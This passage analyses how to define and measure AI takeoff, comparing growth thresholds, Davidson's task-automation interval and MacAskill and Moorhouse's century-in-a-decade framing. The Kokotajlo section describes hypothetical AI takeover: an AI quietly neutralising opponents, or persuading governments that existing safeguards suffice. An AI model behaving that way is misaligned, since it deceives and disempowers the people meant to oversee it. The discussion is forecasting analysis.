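Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy roughly estimates how far growth would rise if AI would normally make it explosive but an unforeseen bottleneck prevented this. He gives an 80% chance that growth in output per head would already be above 5% a year when the bottleneck took effect. He notes that large countries have grown much faster than 5%, and that the step from today's 2% in the richest countries to 5% is much smaller than the step from 5% to 30%. But the bottleneck might already be slowing the richest countries down,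 and he calls the 80% somewhat arbitrary.

Davidson's forecast implies that the choice of threshold matters in a small but significant share of futures. His probabilities give a 9% chance that advanced AI arrives in time but a bottleneck prevents explosive growth. Taking 80% of that gives 7.2%, which is nearly all of the 8% he assigns to growth that rises well above normal without becoming explosive. Both the 7% and 15% economies belong in that group.

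The choice of threshold matters much more if bottlenecks are more likely. The table keeps Davidson's 80–20 split and changes only the chance of a bottleneck in futures where AI would otherwise cause explosive growth.

| Chance of a bottleneck | Growth above 30% | Growth stops between 5% and 30% | Growth stops below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (Davidson) | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
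| 75% | 25% | 60% | 15% |

Someone who shares Matt Clancy's worries about many small bottlenecks should care a lot about whether the threshold is 5%, 20% or 30%, while Davidson can mostly ignore the difference. Clancy doesn't estimate where between 5% and 30% growth would level off.

Theory doesn't narrow the range much either. Davidson considers an economy in which machines do all the work and technology has reached its physical limits. Output then grows at a steady continuous rate of

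g = A_max × s − δ,

where A_max is how many machines' worth of output one machine can produce in a year, s is the share of output that people invest, and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. If people invest 20% of output and 5% of machines wear out, growth settles at 7% a year if A_max is 0.59, at 15% if it is 0.95 and at 30% if it is 1.56. Nobody knows where the physical limits are to anything like that precision.

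Growth could also level off at a rate above all the thresholds. Davidson describes a model by Hanson in which computers take over all human work while their productivity doubles every two years, and growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year.

Growth could also pass 30% for a while and then fall. In Davidson's example, people insist on human carers. The rest of the economy can grow explosively while care is a small part of spending, but cost disease eventually slows growth to the pace at which care improves. Whether this boom would count depends mainly on how long it lasted.

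### Should growth define the threshold at all?

Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that forecasters shouldn't use economic growth to define either the arrival of powerful AI or the speed of takeoff. He thinks the date that matters to people trying to reduce AI risk is the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to influence the outcome. The abilities an AI needs to seize power may differ from those it needs to speed up the economy, and they may take effect sooner. A political faction might pay a million dollars a day for a secret AI adviser, but AI has to cost less than people before it can replace them in ordinary jobs. An AI might not need to seize power openly if it could persuade governments that the existing safeguards were good enough. Kokotajlo also describes two futures in which Christiano's test would mislead. In one,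 useful AI spreads slowly, so growth leaps from 3% to 300% and the economy fails the test, although people had years of warning from weaker systems. In the other, a government project suddenly produces a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI quietly neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one.

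Kokotajlo's argument is strong as a warning against waiting for growth figures. It doesn't require the point of no return to come before faster growth, and he accepts that it could come at the same time or years later. If the two depend on different abilities and different delays, anyone who expects them to coincide has to explain why.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is weaker. By 1700, European powers already ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, though world output was apparently still on its old trend. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, replied that growth was already remarkable by then. Britain's population had grown by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by ancient standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo answered that world output had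 grown at similar rates in several earlier centuries, so an observer might have dismissed the early signs as noise. But he conceded that the industrial revolution was weaker evidence than he had thought for a long gap between the point of no return and faster growth.

The best reason to keep a growth threshold is that people can check it. Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether smaller AI failures had given people a warning, whether many different AI systems existed, and whether the public was worried. He admits this definition has no precise criteria. Two forecasters could disagree, perhaps forever, about whether the point of no return had passed, but they could settle a dispute about 30% growth with a few years of statistics. A growth threshold is still a poor warning sign of AI takeover.

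Cotra's original wording, as Kokotajlo quotes it, avoids some of the problem because it covers software that would make the economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever that was profitable. AI could therefore count as transformative even if slow adoption held growth at 7%, but nobody could check this from growth statistics alone.

### Counting tasks instead

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, considered measuring takeoff by how long growth takes to rise from 5% to 30% a year. This would be easy to measure, but he worried that AI might improve explosively while bottlenecks delayed its effect on output. He instead chose the time from when AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it can automate all of them, weighting tasks by their value in 2020.

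AI has to be able to automate these tasks "readily". This means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work, they could do so within a year if they made it a priority, and there would be enough computing power to run the AI systems. Organisations don't need to have automated the tasks yet. Davidson chose the 20% starting point as a judgement, because he thought AI might reach 5% through a few one-off successes, such as driverless cars, and might already be transforming the world by 50%.

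He estimated the interval in steps:

- He guessed that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10,000 times as much effective computing power as training it to do 20% of them. Effective computing power counts better software as well as more hardware.
- If human investment raised effective computing power about threefold each year, closing that gap would take eight years.
- A fuller model, in which AI also speeds up the research and the economy, shortened this to about five years.
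- Running that model many times with different assumptions gave a median of about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years.

His own estimate, which allows for things the model leaves out, also has a median of three years, but a wider range. He gives a 10% chance that the interval is longer than 20 years.

Takeoff would last much longer than three years by the growth measure he rejected. On Roodman's curve, growth takes about 30 years to rise from 5% to 30%. The two intervals cover different events, so two forecasters could both say "takeoff" and mean changes that differ tenfold in length, without disagreeing about anything.

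Davidson's starting point has a rough equivalent in output. World output was about $100 trillion, and workers received about half of it, so automating 20% of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Added to 3% growth, that gain would make the economy grow by about 6.3% a year if it arrived evenly over three years, or by about 13% if it arrived in a single year. Both rates are below Cotra's range. The end point has no such equivalent, because AI that can do every cognitive task could do far more of each task than people do now, and how much it would raise output depends on the bottlenecks.

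The task measure is closer to what worries Kokotajlo. Davidson thinks that by the end point AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to, even if growth had barely changed. But the measure is hard to apply because the economy has no fixed list of tasks, and AI will create new ones. It is also unclear how much AI can cost and still count as able to do a task. In 2023, Davidson had to infer from estimates of the AI market, which ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

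### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. This is another tenfold speed-up, but of technology, which they define broadly to include scientific discoveries and other intellectual advances. They argue that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Total research effort should therefore grow much faster once AI does as much thinking as people do.

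They illustrate the pace by compressing the century after 1925 into a decade. On this timeline, people walk on the moon in 1929, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the participants had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

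Human thinking, elections and court cases wouldn't speed up to match the faster progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Mathematics and computer science would also speed up more than drug development, which needs slow experiments.

A century of technological progress in a decade can mean growth well below 30% a year, although Davidson used nearly the same phrase to explain his 30% threshold. Speeding up technology tenfold doesn't make output grow ten times as fast. Suppose TFP stands in for technology and grows by 10% a year instead of 1%. If capital earns a third of income, output per worker would grow by 15%. Adding 1% for workforce growth gives 16% in continuous terms, or about 17% a year. Output would grow by more than 30% a year only if capital's share of income rose above about 60%.

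The economy growing steadily at 15% a year would come close to the standard set by MacAskill and Moorhouse, although it never enters Cotra's range. Its TFP growth of 8.7% a year would fit about 87 years of progress into a decade. An economy growing at 7% a year would fit about 38 years of progress into a decade.

TFP is a rough stand-in for scientific and technological progress, because an advance raises it only by raising the measured value of output. An atomic bomb or a proof in pure mathematics might change history without doing so. An article from the Foundation for American Innovation similarly predicts that AI will sharply speed up science and technology, but rejects forecasts of explosive economic growth.
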